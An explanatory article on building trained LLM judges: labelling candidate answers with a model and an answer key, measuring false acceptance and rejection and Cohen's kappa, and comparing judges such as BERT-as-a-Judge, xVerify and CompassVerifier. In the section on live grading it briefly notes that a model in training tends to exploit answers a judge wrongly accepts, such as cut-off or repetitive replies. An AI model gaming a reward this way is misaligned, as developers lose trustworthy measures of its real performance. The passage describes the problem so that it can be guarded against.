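# Labelling a judge's training data with a commercial AI model and an answer key

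## Trained judges, training scores and answer keys

A judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Developers use judges to compare models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and to supply the reward when they train a model by trial and error. Any capable general-purpose model can act as a judge if its instructions describe the task. A trained judge is a model, usually a small one, that developers have fine-tuned for grading by continuing its training on examples of graded answers. The person or system that graded those examples is the labeller, and each grade is a label. A correct answer given to the labeller for comparison is a reference answer, or answer key, and a grade made with one is a reference-conditioned label.

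### Why free text needs a judge

One question in FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, is how much the manufacturer 3M spent on capital investment in fiscal year 2018, in millions of US dollars, according to its cash flow statement. The reference answer is 1,577 million dollars. *KARL* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search documents, includes one agent's reply, a paragraph that cites two pages of the annual filing, gives the figure once in accountants' brackets and once without them, and comments on how accountants classify the item.

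A human reader can see that the reply is right. A program that compares it with the key character by character marks it wrong because the reply contains other words. A program that looks for the key anywhere in the reply marks this one right, but it also marks "1.577 billion dollars" wrong and accepts a reply that mentions 1,577 million dollars but says that figure is incorrect.

One common workaround is to tell the model to finish with a set phrase such as "Final answer:" and to extract whatever follows. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tried this on 36 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) and 15 tasks. On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B broke the format in over 60% of its replies, and its measured accuracy was 30 points lower with the extraction rule than with a large grading model that had the key in its prompt.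 On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B fell 18 places in the ranking, largely because of how it phrased its answers. An extracted answer may also be written differently from the key. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, give the examples of "1000" and "10³", and "one hundred" and "100". They also point out that models that reason at length produce intermediate results and sometimes overturn their first answer, so a rule can easily extract the wrong number.

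String matching, which checks whether a reply contains the key, can still rank models well. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) graded nine models on short-answer trivia questions, and string matching put them in almost the same order as human graders did (a rank correlation of 0.99). But a training label has to be right for the individual answer, and on individual answers string matching agreed with people much less than the best language-model judges did.

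Someone must still decide how much numerical error a judge should accept. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, allow an error of 1% when the question is about a single value in a single paper, and 5% when it is about a median. Under the 1% rule, "1.58 billion dollars" is a correct answer to the 3M question (0.2% off), but "1.6 billion" is not (1.5% off). Both are correct under the 5% rule. The finance grading prompt in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) is stricter, and generally requires an exact match after converting units if the question sets no rounding rule.

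### What a training example contains

A full training example for the 3M question might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | What was 3M's capital expenditure in fiscal year 2018, in millions of US dollars? |
| Candidate answer | "3M spent about 1.58 billion dollars on property, plant and equipment." |
| Reference answer (optional) | 1,577 million dollars |
| Grading rule (optional) | Accept an error of up to 1% |
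| Written reason (optional) | "1.58 billion is 1,580 million, which is 0.2% above the reference." |
| Label | Right |

A judge's training example needs only a question, a candidate answer and a label. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, trained their judge on those three, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues added the reference answer. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, built some of the fullest examples: the judge receives an instruction, a response, a scoring rubric and a reference answer, and learns to write feedback followed by a score. The feedback comes first because a language model writes from left to right, so the score can draw on the reasoning before it. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) also puts the reason before the verdict.

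The label itself can take three forms:

- A right-or-wrong verdict: "1.58 billion dollars" is right.
- A graded score: the correct figure without a source page gets 4 out of 5.
- A pairwise choice: a reply of 1,577 million dollars beats a reply of 1,577 billion.

Right-or-wrong verdicts suit questions with a definite answer. Chen and colleagues consider it unreliable to get these verdicts from a judge that gives scores, by counting everything above a cut-off as right, because such judges were never trained to make the yes-or-no decision. Graded scores can give credit for partial work. In *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), one question about a software company's revenue growth has the answer 1.74%. The rubric gives ten points for that figure and between one and five for each step on the way, so an analyst who makes a mistake in the last division still earns points for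 the earlier steps.

Pairwise choices can reveal differences too small to show up in separate scores. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Ten models make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Developers can also combine pairwise comparison with single-answer scoring. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, the training data pair each answer with a synthetic one that should get the opposite verdict, but the finished judge only grades single answers.

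### Who grades whom

The study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues has four separate roles. The graded models are the 36 that answered the questions. The labeller is Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a language model not among the 36, which used the question and answer key to label each answer as correct or incorrect. The trained judge is a fine-tuned version of EuroBERT that has only 210 million parameters and takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. The human checkers are eleven people who graded a random sample of the same answers.

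Researchers use different terms for these models. Thakur and colleagues call the model being graded the "exam-taker", while others call a labelling model the teacher and the trained judge a student or a proxy judge. Misreading the percentages is a more serious risk. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that people agreed with the labeller 97.5% of the time, and that the trained judge scored 98.5% on a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, but that score also measures agreement with the labeller. Neither number directly measures how often the trained judge agrees with people. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) do measure this in *How2Everything*, and report 80.5% for a judge with 8 billion parameters that learned from a commercial model's labels. Their task is also much harder to grade, because the judge has to decide whether a set of how-to instructions contains a mistake serious enough to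 defeat its purpose.

One model can fill several of these roles. For *Prometheus*, GPT-4 wrote the responses to be graded, the reference answers, the feedback and the scores.

### Where the answer key comes from

An expert or a language model may write the reference answer, or a program may compute it from data. Only expert-written and computed answers should be called ground truth, and both kinds can be wrong.

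The expert-written answer keys in *BigFinanceBench* show how much care a good key takes. A second finance specialist independently verified the answer to each of the 928 questions, and the author and reviewer revised the item until they agreed. The review logs contain substantive comments or edits for 81% of the items, which suggests that first drafts by professionals often need work.

Published answer keys for very hard questions have turned out to be much less reliable than one might expect. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark that covers many academic fields. It confirmed only 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not every revision changed the answer, since some faults were in the question or the worked solution. On the items with a faulty question or key, eight leading models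 scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repair, so a good part of their apparent failure came from the benchmark. A June 2026 update for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a set of research-level mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

These are extreme cases, and a figure printed in a cash flow statement is far easier to verify. Lin and colleagues had an outsider check 100 of their answer keys for general-knowledge questions. The outsider disagreed with 7, and the researchers attributed about half of those disagreements to haste.

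Answer keys computed from a database avoid clerical errors but retain any faults in the data. Han and colleagues computed 755 answers about perovskite solar cells, a type of thin-film cell, by querying a database of 45,441 device records. An audit found 13 records with implausibly high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor or dim light, where efficiency figures aren't comparable with those for sunlight. Six of the 755 answers rest on such records. These six make almost no difference to the results, but a labeller that follows them may still produce wrong labels.

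There is less reason to trust an answer key written by a model. In *Prometheus*, the reference answer is a response that GPT-4 wrote when told to produce one worth 5 out of 5. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract their reference procedures from web pages, so the content usually came from people. They then had GPT-4.1 check the extracted procedures, and it accepted 96.6% of them. A model's approval of its own extractions is weak evidence that they are correct, and Chang and colleagues say they do not treat the references as perfect ground truth.

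### Two error rates and Cohen's kappa

A judge or labeller that gives right-or-wrong verdicts can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means marking a wrong answer right, and its rate is the share of all wrong answers that are marked right. False rejection means marking a right answer wrong, and its rate is the share of all right answers that are marked wrong. In the 3M example, passing "1,577 billion dollars" is a false acceptance, and failing "1.577 billion" is a false rejection, provided the grading rule allows either unit.

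The solar-cell study has figures that make a convenient worked example. One of its judges was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, which graded with the computed key in its prompt. Scaled to 1,000 answers, its verdicts come out roughly like this:

| | Judge marks right | Judge marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 170 | 34 | 204 |
| Answer is wrong | 82 | 714 | 796 |
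| Total | 252 | 748 | 1,000 |

The judge's false acceptance rate is about 10% (82 of 796 wrong answers), and its false rejection rate is about 17% (34 of 204 right answers). Although its error rate is higher on right answers, it overestimates accuracy, reporting 25.2% when the true figure is 20.4%, because there are many more wrong answers than right ones.

The judge's verdict matches the truth for 170 + 714 = 884 answers, or 88.4%. That sounds better than it is. A grader that marked every answer wrong without reading it would already reach 79.6% on this set. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

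$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the truth, 0.884 in this case. The other term, $p_e$, is the share that would match by luck if both sides kept their overall proportions of "right" and "wrong" but assigned those labels to answers at random. Both would mark an answer right with probability 0.204 × 0.252 = 0.051, and both would mark it wrong with probability 0.796 × 0.748 = 0.595. So $p_e$ is about 0.647, and kappa is (0.884 − 0.647) / (1 − 0.647), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the grader that marks everything wrong would get.

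Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so kappas from different test sets aren't directly comparable. With the same two error rates, this judge would score 0.73 on a test set in which half the answers are right. Kappa is also symmetric, so swapping the judge and the truth doesn't change it. This makes it usable between two graders when neither can be assumed correct, but it also means that kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh. Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to a similar measure, Scott's pi, because of theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's pi computes the chance term from the average of the two graders' proportions, which in this example also gives 0.67.

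Raw agreement and average scores can both mislead. Thakur and colleagues found judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. An average can also be accurate when many individual grades are wrong. When Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade from retrieved passages instead of the answer key, its grades gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true 20.4%. It had rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones, and the two kinds of error cancelled out.

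### From human labels to model labels

In 2021, Lin and colleagues trained a judge for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The researchers labelled about 15,500 model answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. For each answer they picked one of 13 descriptions, such as "mostly true" or "contradiction". Each description had a fixed truth score, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as true. They added 6,900 examples from their own lists of true and false reference answers, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters on the whole set. The reference answers served as extra training examples, and the judge had no answer key while grading.

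To test the judge, Lin and colleagues left out one family of models at a time, trained the judge on the rest, and compared its verdicts on the missing family with their own. They reported an accuracy of 90–96%. The detailed results vary more, with 83% for the smallest model of one family and 80% for GPT-3 when it wrote in the style of a blog post. Some of the high figures also depend heavily on the mix of true and false answers. When a prompt nudged GPT-3 towards falsehoods, the judge was right 93.6% of the time, but calling every answer false would have scored 87.5%.

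Still, the approach worked. Its weakness was the labour, because the judge was only meant for those 817 questions and a new set would presumably have needed another round of grading by hand. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" in 2023, and showed that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot replies matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement on preferences doesn't establish that a model can judge whether a number is correct, but it made model labels look like a reasonable substitute, and they cost far less. For their 2026 judge, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about a million model-made labels, more than sixty times as many as Lin and colleagues had made by hand, and collected 3,212 human labels as a check.

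## How the labels are made, step by step

BERT-as-a-Judge, trained by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, is a good example to follow from start to finish because its task is simple (deciding whether an answer matches the key) and the researchers published their prompts and a breakdown of their human check. They labelled the data with Nemotron-Super-v1.5, an open-weight model from Nvidia, but a developer using a commercial model would follow the same steps.

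### Collecting questions and candidate answers

The procedure starts with questions that already have reference answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took theirs from 15 public benchmarks of three kinds: multiple-choice questions, questions about a supplied passage, and mathematics problems with a short final answer. Only seven came with separate training questions, so the judge learned from those: MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (multiple choice), SQuAD-v2 and HotpotQA (passages), and GSM8K and MATH (mathematics). The other eight served only as tests. The procedure uses each benchmark's answer key as given, including any errors in it.

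Next, the 36 models generate candidate answers. They range from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, so their answers are a mix of right answers, near misses and nonsense. Training data from strong models alone would contain few mistakes, while the mistakes from weak models alone would be mostly obvious.

Developers should collect training answers in the same form as the answers the judge will grade. A judge trained on answers that end with the set phrase "Final answer:" agreed with the labeller on only 84.3% of free-form answers to passage questions, while a judge trained on free-form answers agreed on 91.6%.

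### Prompting the labeller and reading its verdict

The labeller's prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. Its main rule is that a candidate is correct only if its final answer means the same as the reference answer, regardless of the reasoning before it. The labeller must not use outside knowledge, and must end its reply with "Final answer: True" or "Final answer: False". The researchers ran the labeller with its extended reasoning mode switched off.

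Both rules are sensible for this task, but they can produce bad labels. A candidate that reaches the right number through faulty working is marked correct, which is a problem if developers later want the judge to reward good reasoning. The ban on outside knowledge prevents the labeller from overruling a correct key, but also means it can't catch errors in the key. If someone had mistyped the 3M figure as 1,757 million dollars, a labeller following the rule would reject every correct answer.

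A short program then reads the verdict from the end of the reply. This is the extraction problem again, although a capable labeller rarely breaks such a simple format. Weaker models are less reliable. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports that an open-weight chatbot with 13 billion parameters, asked to score pairs of answers, failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77% of the questions. Developers have to decide what to do with unreadable verdicts. Counting them as "wrong" can add false rejections, and dropping them probably removes the more unusual answers from the training data.

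### Filtering the labels and checking them by hand

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues balanced their roughly one million labels across the three kinds of task and the 36 models. Balancing stops any one benchmark or model from dominating the data, but it doesn't remove wrong labels. Other developers run the labeller several times on each answer and keep only the answers on which its verdicts agree. This removes some errors, but also many hard cases.

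In the hand check, the 3,212 annotations from the eleven human graders matched the labeller's verdicts 97.5% of the time, with little variation between benchmarks (96.3% to 99.4%). The researchers then sorted the 80 disagreements by cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The answer was ambiguous and could reasonably go either way | 33% |
| A long answer with several intermediate results confused the labeller | 22% |
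| The human misread something | 19% |
| The labeller misread something | 17% |
| The answer and the key differed subtly in meaning | 9% |

People misread about as many answers as the labeller did, roughly 15 against 14, so some of the disagreements are human mistakes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate that under 1.25% of all labels have errors serious enough to bias the judge. I would worry most about the long answers, since a judge can learn an error that has a recognisable trigger. A random sample also consists mostly of easy cases, so a high agreement figure is weak evidence of agreement on the hard ones.

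### Training the judge and testing it

The judge is EuroBERT, a small model that takes the question, the candidate and the reference as input and returns a probability that the candidate is correct, rather than writing text. Training took one pass through the data and about 20 GPU-hours. For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, 100,000 labels worked about as well as a million, and only the passage questions clearly benefited from more. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from improving the first 100,000 labels than from buying another 900,000.

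Developers also choose what to include in the judge's input. Removing the question lowered the judge's agreement with the labeller from 89.2% to 84.2% on passage questions but left it at 93.9% on mathematics, where comparing two expressions is usually enough to mark an answer.

The results, again as agreement with the labeller, were as follows:

| Kind of question | Extraction rule | Trained judge |
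|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

The judge also performed about as well on answers from models it hadn't seen in training. When the researchers retrained it without certain models' answers, agreement on those answers usually changed by less than a point and fell by three points at most.

The results are less impressive than they look. The judge scored 89.8% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, but a grader that rejected every answer would have scored about 80%, because most models got most of the problems wrong. The small judge's advantage over larger untrained judges also depends on the benchmark. On SQuAD-v2, which was in its training data, it scored 89.3%, against 81.1% for both Qwen-3 14B and Gemma-3 12B. On DROP, a passage benchmark it hadn't trained on, it scored 88.2%, below both larger models (89.5%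 and 92.5%). Some of its advantage seems to come from having learned how this labeller grades the benchmarks it trained on.

The last step should be a test on human labels that played no part in training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used the labeller's verdicts instead, and estimated agreement with people from a formula:

$$A_H = \rho A_S + (1-\rho)(1-A_S)$$

Here $A_S$ is the judge's agreement with the labeller, $\rho$ is the labeller's agreement with people, and $A_H$ is the judge's agreement with people. The first term covers answers on which all three agree. The second covers answers on which the labeller disagrees with both the judge and the human, who must then agree with each other because there are only two possible verdicts. On MMLU, $A_S$ is 98.5% and $\rho$ is 96.4%, so $A_H$ is 95.0%.

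The formula assumes that the judge's disagreements with the labeller are unrelated to the labeller's own errors, which is doubtful for a judge trained to imitate the labeller. But the assumption matters little here, because with these two percentages the true figure must lie between 94.9% and 97.9% whether or not it holds. For passage questions the range is wider, from about 86% to 92%, and a direct test against human labels would be more informative.

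### JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus

Earlier judges mostly graded open-ended chatbot replies, which rarely have a single correct answer. For JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues collected 105,000 tasks and paired up answers, mostly from 11 open-weight models. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and explained its scores, once without a reference answer and once with one. Its scores and judgements differed between the two rounds for most pairs. The references came from public datasets, some of which, such as Alpaca-GPT4, consist of model-written text. The researchers spent about $4,000 on 100,000 training examples, or four cents each.

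A judge has to train on the same kind of input that it will receive later. In a small experiment with 3,500 training examples, a judge trained and tested without references agreed with GPT-4 75.9% of the time, and one trained and tested with them agreed 80.2% of the time. When the first judge received references at test time, its agreement fell to 73.1%. Randomly leaving out the reference in some training examples solved the problem, and the resulting judge agreed with GPT-4 76.9% of the time without references and 80.4% with them.

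JudgeLM reports that its largest model agrees with GPT-4 about 89% of the time. Zhu and colleagues relabelled the 5,000 validation pairs without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, to check its labels, but they still scored the judges against GPT-4's labels. On a separate test with human labels, the largest judge agreed with people 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues took GPT-4's figure from the test's creators.

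Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, had no answer keys for their judge, Auto-J. They wrote 332 criteria for 58 kinds of request, such as planning an event or writing an email, and gave GPT-4 the relevant criteria as a guide. Their pairs of replies came from datasets in which people had already recorded a preference, so they discarded every pair on which GPT-4's verdict differed from the human choice, which left 3,436. This filtering takes little extra work, but Auto-J is never trained on the right verdict for pairs that GPT-4 gets wrong, because those pairs are removed and not corrected. The filtering also couldn't be used for the 960 single replies in the training data. For those, GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, and then merged them into a final rating.

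Auto-J agreed with people on 54.8% of test pairs, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4, which had labelled its training data. Both figures are low partly because the test was strict. It allowed ties, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two replies.

In Prometheus, GPT-4 wrote both the answer key and the scores. The key can keep the scores consistent, but it adds no independent knowledge. If GPT-4 misunderstands a question, the reference answer and the score will probably both be wrong in the same way. A judge trained on labels like these can also pick up a preference for GPT-4's writing style.

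### xVerify and CompassVerifier

Two projects from 2025 returned to questions with definite answers and put more work into filtering. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 answers from 19 models on 24 benchmarks and selected about 47,500 for training and testing. GPT-4o was given the correct answers and labelled each response twice, with a different prompt each time. Eight human annotators then labelled both test sets in full, along with the harder mathematics problems in the training set and every training answer on which GPT-4o's two verdicts differed. The remaining training labels came from GPT-4o alone, so an error it made under both prompts would have gone uncorrected.

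The annotators followed written rules for many awkward cases. A reply is wrong if it names the right option letter but gives the text of a different option, if it keeps changing its answer and never settles on one, or if it is irrelevant but happens to contain the answer from the key.

Chen and colleagues then added variants of the labelled examples, such as by rewriting 2,700 as 2.7 × 10³. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples. GPT-4o proposed most of the mathematical rewrites. Each variant keeps the original's label, so the label is wrong if the rewrite accidentally changes the value.

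*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with over 1.3 million answers and used open-weight labellers. Three Qwen2.5 models graded every answer, and the researchers dropped those on which all three agreed as too easy to be useful. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest several times with different prompts. Answers with consistent verdicts went into the training pool. People labelled about 5,000 of the disputed ones, and the most valuable of those went mainly into the test set. Most of the disputed answers turned out to be wrong, which suggests that model labellers tend to err by accepting wrong answers.

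The project had a third label, "invalid", for replies that break off or repeat themselves endlessly, for refusals, and for questions with a faulty answer key. With only two labels, a labeller would have to call these right or wrong, and a faulty question would then count against the model that answered it.

| Judge | Source of the training labels | Source of the test labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-as-a-Judge | Nemotron-Super-v1.5, one verdict per answer | The same model |
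| xVerify | GPT-4o where its two verdicts agreed, people for disagreements and harder mathematics | People |
| CompassVerifier | Mainly DeepSeek-V3 where its verdicts agreed, plus synthetic examples | People, mostly on disputed answers |

CompassVerifier also used human review indirectly. Experts went through 5,000 labelled examples, wrote down why verdicts had failed, and grouped the reasons into more than 20 types. For example, when a question asks for a simplified expression, a labeller tends to wrongly accept equivalent expressions that aren't simplified. The researchers turned the types into templates and used them to generate new training examples. These examples raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.4%. Adding equivalent forms of formulas instead raised it to 86.7%, and doing both raised it to 87.5%.

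### How a small judge can match GPT-4o

The xVerify judges did about as well as GPT-4o, and some did slightly better. The table gives their accuracy against human labels, on benchmarks that were also in the training data and on seven that weren't:

| Judge | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 96.39% | 96.18% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 96.95% | 95.92% |
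| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.85% | 95.53% |
| xVerify, 7 billion | 97.50% | 96.37% |
| xVerify, 14 billion | 97.16% | 96.65% |

On the new benchmarks, the best judge in the table beat GPT-4o by only about 30 answers out of 6,468, and the smallest judge lost to it.

A model trained on GPT-4o's labels can outperform GPT-4o, for several plausible reasons. Because the judge is given the answer key, it mainly has to find the final answer and decide whether two expressions match, and a small model can practise that on 43,000 examples. The training labels were also better than a single GPT-4o verdict, since people had settled the cases on which GPT-4o contradicted itself. Those people followed the same rules when they labelled the test sets, so the trained judge had seen the rules applied many times, while GPT-4o only had a short prompt. Finally, a small model can't easily learn mistakes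 that follow no pattern, so if GPT-4o occasionally misreads an answer at random, the judge will still mostly learn the rule.

The result is consistent with corrected labels letting a judge surpass its labeller, but it doesn't show how much the corrections contributed. Measuring that would require training a second judge on the uncorrected labels, and Chen and colleagues report no such comparison. The human test labels were essential for testing whether the judge could beat its labeller. When the labeller's own verdicts are treated as the truth, as they were for BERT-as-a-Judge, the labeller scores 100% by definition, so no judge can beat it.

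Another laboratory's test gave more mixed results. On the disputed answers that Liu and colleagues collected, the smallest xVerify judge had an average accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 76.4% for GPT-4o. But the lead came almost entirely from multiple-choice questions, where xVerify scored 95.7% and GPT-4o 80.0%. GPT-4o scored 79.7% on short text answers, compared with 64.7% for xVerify, and was also better on formulas. I think the small judge had learned the conventions of multiple-choice grading very well, but lacked the knowledge to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

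CompassVerifier's 7-billion-parameter judge beat its labeller, DeepSeek-V3, by a wider margin, 87.5% to 79.1%. The test puts DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage, because it consists largely of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged inconsistently. The general models in these comparisons also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show that a small judge would match a current commercial model.

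### Labels made once and verdicts bought live

The labels described so far are a fixed set. The developer pays for them once and can then inspect them, correct them and reuse them for the next judge, even if the company that provides the commercial model changes or withdraws it. A developer could also skip the trained judge and have the commercial model grade each new answer live while another model trains.

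Live grading needs many more verdicts. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o grade a test set of 6,122 answers, or about 0.2 cents per answer. A training run of 1,000 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts per question, would need about a million verdicts. At the same price, that would cost roughly $2,200, and another run of the same size would cost the same again.

Quality control is also harder, because a live verdict changes the model in training before anyone can check the verdict. Since that model is learning to get high scores, training will tend to produce more of any kind of answer the judge wrongly accepts. Liu and colleagues consider cut-off and repetitive replies especially open to this exploitation. A trained judge has the same weakness when it supplies live rewards, but the developer can study a fixed copy and retrain the judge when a fault appears.

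Liu and colleagues tested live rewards only with open-weight judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Accuracy was 2.7% before training. Afterward it depended on the source of the rewards: 8.9% with a rule-based checker, 19.8% with the general model Qwen3-14B, and 21.2% with CompassVerifier, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge.

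A fixed set of labels goes out of date because the model in training improves and its answers look less and less like the ones the labeller graded. The judge then has to rely on what it learned from the answers of older, weaker models. Developers can deal with this by labelling a new batch of answers from time to time and checking a sample by hand before they retrain the judge.

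## What the correct answer does for the labeller

An answer key lets a labeller compare two answers instead of having to work out the right one, or at least enough of it to spot a mistake. A finance question in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows how different these two tasks are. A company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. What expense belongs in its 2023 accounts? Accounting rules let the company spread the cost of such low-value items evenly over the lease. Nine of the 24 months fall in 2023, so the expense is $21,000 × 9/24 = $7,875.

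Suppose a model answers "$3,000, because that is what the company paid in 2023". A labeller with the answer key can reject this without knowing any accounting. Otherwise, it has to know the relevant accounting rule, and if it doesn't, the explanation will probably sound convincing.

The key also shows the labeller what the question means. A question about the most efficient solar cell may or may not include tandem cells, which combine several light-absorbing layers. Even a labeller who knew every published efficiency might not know whether the question writer meant to include them.

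Researchers usually test how much an answer key helps judges. The results should carry over to labellers, which get the same inputs and return the same kind of verdict.

### Solar-cell questions with and without the key

The perovskite study by Han and colleagues (November 2026) isolates the effect of the key well, because its answers are computed and a model could recall few of them from memory. The 755 questions range from looking up one value in one paper to finding medians, counts and trends across many papers. Six systems answered every question, giving 4,530 answers. All six used the same model, Qwen3-14B, and differed only in what it could look up: nothing, passages from one of four search methods, or passages plus a database it could query.

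Three judges then graded every answer under three conditions. In the first, the judge got the computed answer and the rule for acceptable error. In the second, it got what the system had retrieved, which was up to eight passages and any database queries with their results. In the third, it got only the question and the answer being graded.

| Judge | Information | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
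|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
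| | Question and answer only | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Claude mislabelled about 27 of the 4,530 answers when it had the answer key, and about 680 when it saw only the question and the answer to be labelled. The key helped more than a better model did, since Qwen3-8B with the key did better than Claude without it. Without the key, the two Qwen judges matched the truth on 55.2% and 49.2% of answers, while rejecting every answer would have matched it on 79.6%.

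The retrieved material barely helped Claude. Eight passages can't confirm a median over hundreds of papers. Claude also did surprisingly badly on questions about a single paper, accepting 35.0% of the wrong answers without the material and 30.0% with it. A solar-cell paper reports its best cell alongside control cells and other versions, so a wrong answer is often a real number from the right paper. Company filings cause the same problem because last year's figure is usually in the next column.

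When Claude had only the question and answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that used the database. When it also had the queries and their results, it caught some bugs, such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0%. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

Running the labeller twice and keeping only consistent verdicts wouldn't have removed most of these errors. When the researchers regraded 300 answers without the key, 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same.

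Some of the gap has other explanations. The judges with the key also got the rule for acceptable error, so part of their advantage may come from knowing how strict to be. And since Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers, two of the three judges were grading their own answers or those of a closely related model. This may be why, without the key, both Qwen judges ranked the system that couldn't look anything up as the best of the six. It was the worst, with only 4.2% of its answers right, but Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Neither explanation accounts for why Claude did so much worse on medians, comparisons and trends.

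The study treats the answer key as the truth, so the kappa of 0.982 measures how accurately Claude applies the key and can't be used to detect errors in it.

### How opposite errors cancelled out

In the earlier example of cancelling errors, Claude graded with the retrieved material and put overall accuracy at 20.8%, against a true 20.4%. Per 1,000 answers, it rejected about 68 of the 204 right answers (33.2%) and accepted about 71 of the 796 wrong ones (8.9%), so the number it marked right was close to the true number.

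Claude's errors also nearly cancelled out within the database system alone, where its error rate was higher. The system's true accuracy was 52.6%, and Claude reported 52.2%. Per 1,000 answers, Claude wrongly rejected about 127 and wrongly accepted about 123. About a quarter of the labels were therefore wrong, but a developer who compared only the two averages would see a difference of 0.4 points and wrongly conclude that Claude can grade these answers without a key. A judge trained on these labels would learn from all of the roughly 250 mistakes per 1,000. Developers can use known error rates to correct the average, but not to find out which labels are wrong.

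The two kinds of error cancel out only because of the particular mix of right and wrong answers. If 60% of the answers had been right, the same error rates (33.2% on right answers and 8.9% on wrong ones) would have given a reported accuracy of about 44%.

### Questions the labeller can't answer itself

The questions Krumdick and colleagues used were more ordinary, and the judges could answer many of them. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions. Six models answered all 200, giving 1,200 responses. Each response received three human grades, and graders counted a response as wrong if it contained any mistake. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

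They then split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly when it was one of the models being graded. The table gives the kappa between judge and human graders for right-or-wrong verdicts on single responses:

| Judge | Did the judge answer correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
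| | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

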